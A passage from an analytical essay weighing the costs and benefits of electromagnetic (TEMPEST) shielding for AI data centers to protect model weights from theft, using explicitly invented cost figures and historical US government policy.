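The following costs are invented. Fully shielding a hall during construction costs $100 million. Retrofitting an unprepared hall costs $400 million, including $250 million for three months of lost computing. Preparing a hall for a shield costs $20 million, and adding the shield later costs another $120 million. The table gives the expected cost of each plan, which depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to need the shield eventually.

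| Chance of needing the shield | Wait | Prepare now, finish if necessary | Build it all now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8 million | $22 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $40 million | $32 million | $100 million |
| 30% | $120 million | $56 million | $100 million |
| 80% | $320 million | $116 million | $100 million |

With these numbers, preparation is the cheapest plan for any probability between about 7 and 67 percent. This assumes workers can finish the shield while the machines are running. If they had to close the hall for a month, the range would shrink to between 10 and 39 percent. The table also omits the risk of theft while the hall is unfinished, and that risk favors building early.

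Early spending on a shield is easier to justify if it also protects keys and weakens signals from planted transmitters. Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 now, even if nobody deploys all of them immediately, because the country would otherwise need years to protect its AI systems if it suddenly had to.

Waiting has advantages that are not shown in the table. Accelerators become obsolete within a few years and large developers keep building new halls, so a developer that decides later to add shielding can build it into a new hall and move its most valuable model there. By then it will also know more about how much racks in use radiate. Nevo himself recommends studying which existing facilities are suitable for retrofitting, then building small pilot sites that only run trained models, before full-scale construction.

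Early shielding also takes money and attention away from more likely attack routes. In the weak column of the first table, closing the emanation route gained 0.42 points, and making a network intrusion one point less likely gained almost the same. If the shielding project distracted the security team enough to leave a network intrusion two points more likely than it would otherwise have been, the developer would be less secure than without the project.

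The US government's experience supports caution about spending on emanation protection. In 1991, the CIA's inspector general called for a review of TEMPEST requirements inside the United States. According to the Joint Security Commission, the outcome suggested that agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a vulnerability that was very unlikely to be exploited. The commission called strict domestic TEMPEST rules a prime example of excessive security and recommended using TEMPEST measures domestically only in response to specific threat data.

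The commission's reasoning applies partly to AI data centers. Agencies that had stopped requiring TEMPEST protection argued that a foreign government would be reluctant to risk such an operation on American soil, where it would need expertise, a position close to the target, and considerable time. Reading a frontier model's weights would require even more expertise, a closer position, and more time. But the commission also wanted an active TEMPEST program overseas, so a developer can't rely on its advice in the same way for a data center abroad. Some agencies also kept their protection because they expected technical advances to make emanations more dangerous, and newer attacks on GPUs and encryption keys suggest that they have.

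The governments that use these measures also advise assessing the threat before paying for protection. DSD's *Emanations and Cabling Security*, an older Australian handbook, recommends countermeasures only where a risk assessment shows they are needed, and suggests giving lower priority to data unrelated to national security. GAO reported that a 1990 Pentagon directive provided for evaluations before countermeasures.

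*NSTISSI 7000*, a US government instruction on TEMPEST, required a review of certain facilities that handle national security information but did not require countermeasures at all of them. Where countermeasures were needed, the reviewer was to recommend the most cost-effective one that kept the signals within the inspectable space, roughly the area where the owner can find and remove an eavesdropper. If SL5's call for protection "equivalent" to Top Secret rules works the same way, a data center on a large fenced site might satisfy it with little or no shielding.

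### Three packages

A developer could start with distance and device bans, then shield its key-management hardware and any storage that handles keys, and finally shield the whole compute hall. The comparison below again uses invented numbers, starting with a 2 percent chance that an attacker steals the weights through emanations alone and a 6 percent chance that an attacker steals an encrypted weight file and recovers its key from emanations.

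Distance and device bans halve both figures, to 1 and 3 percent. Shielding the key hardware and storage lowers the figure for the key route to 1 percent, but not to zero, because the accelerators also hold working keys. Shielding the hall lowers the figures for the two routes to 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The break-even costs are for each additional step and assume a loss of $10 billion.

| Package | Chance of theft, strong defenses elsewhere | Break-even for this step, strong defenses | Break-even for this step, weak defenses |
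|---|---|---|---|
| No emanation protection | 21.0% | | |
| Distance and device bans | 17.7% | $340 million | $82 million |
| Also key hardware and storage | 16.0% | $170 million | $42 million |
| Also the whole compute hall | 14.9% | $110 million | $27 million |

Device bans and added distance around the building are worth the money under almost any assumptions if the site has room. The land in the earlier example cost $1.5 million, and a phone ban requires little spending beyond lockers and guards, though it causes some inconvenience. Jaikaran and Benson note that data centers already have some protection because they stand apart from other buildings and run many machines at once, which masks the signals of each. A developer should stop at these two measures if it still has serious security gaps elsewhere, if it controls the land around its building, or if it expects attackers to take the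 easiest route.

The case for shielding key hardware depends on an attacker being able to steal the encrypted file. Three enclosures at $1.5 million each, plus an equal amount for installation and upkeep, would cost $9 million, well below the break-even cost even with weak defenses. For a company that would lose only $1 billion, the break-even cost is $17 million with strong defenses but $4.2 million with weak ones, so such a company with weak defenses should fix its network first.

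Shielding the whole hall is much harder to justify with these numbers. At the assumed price of $100 million, it barely pays for itself with strong defenses, and a four-day delay would make it cost more than it is worth. With weak defenses, it costs almost four times what it is worth. Shielding is easier to justify for a government that puts the loss at $100 billion, or for a developer with good reason to think states are far ahead of published research. It is also easier to justify if the hall's accelerators hold long-lived keys, if a stranger can rent the building next door, or if inspectors can't rule out planted transmitters.

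A developer who finds those assumptions plausible can still spend less by shielding a smaller space. Designers of TEMPEST facilities keep costs down by enclosing only the equipment that handles sensitive data. If a frontier model used for internal research runs on a tenth of the racks, the developer can put those racks in a separate shielded room and leave the rest of the hall unshielded.
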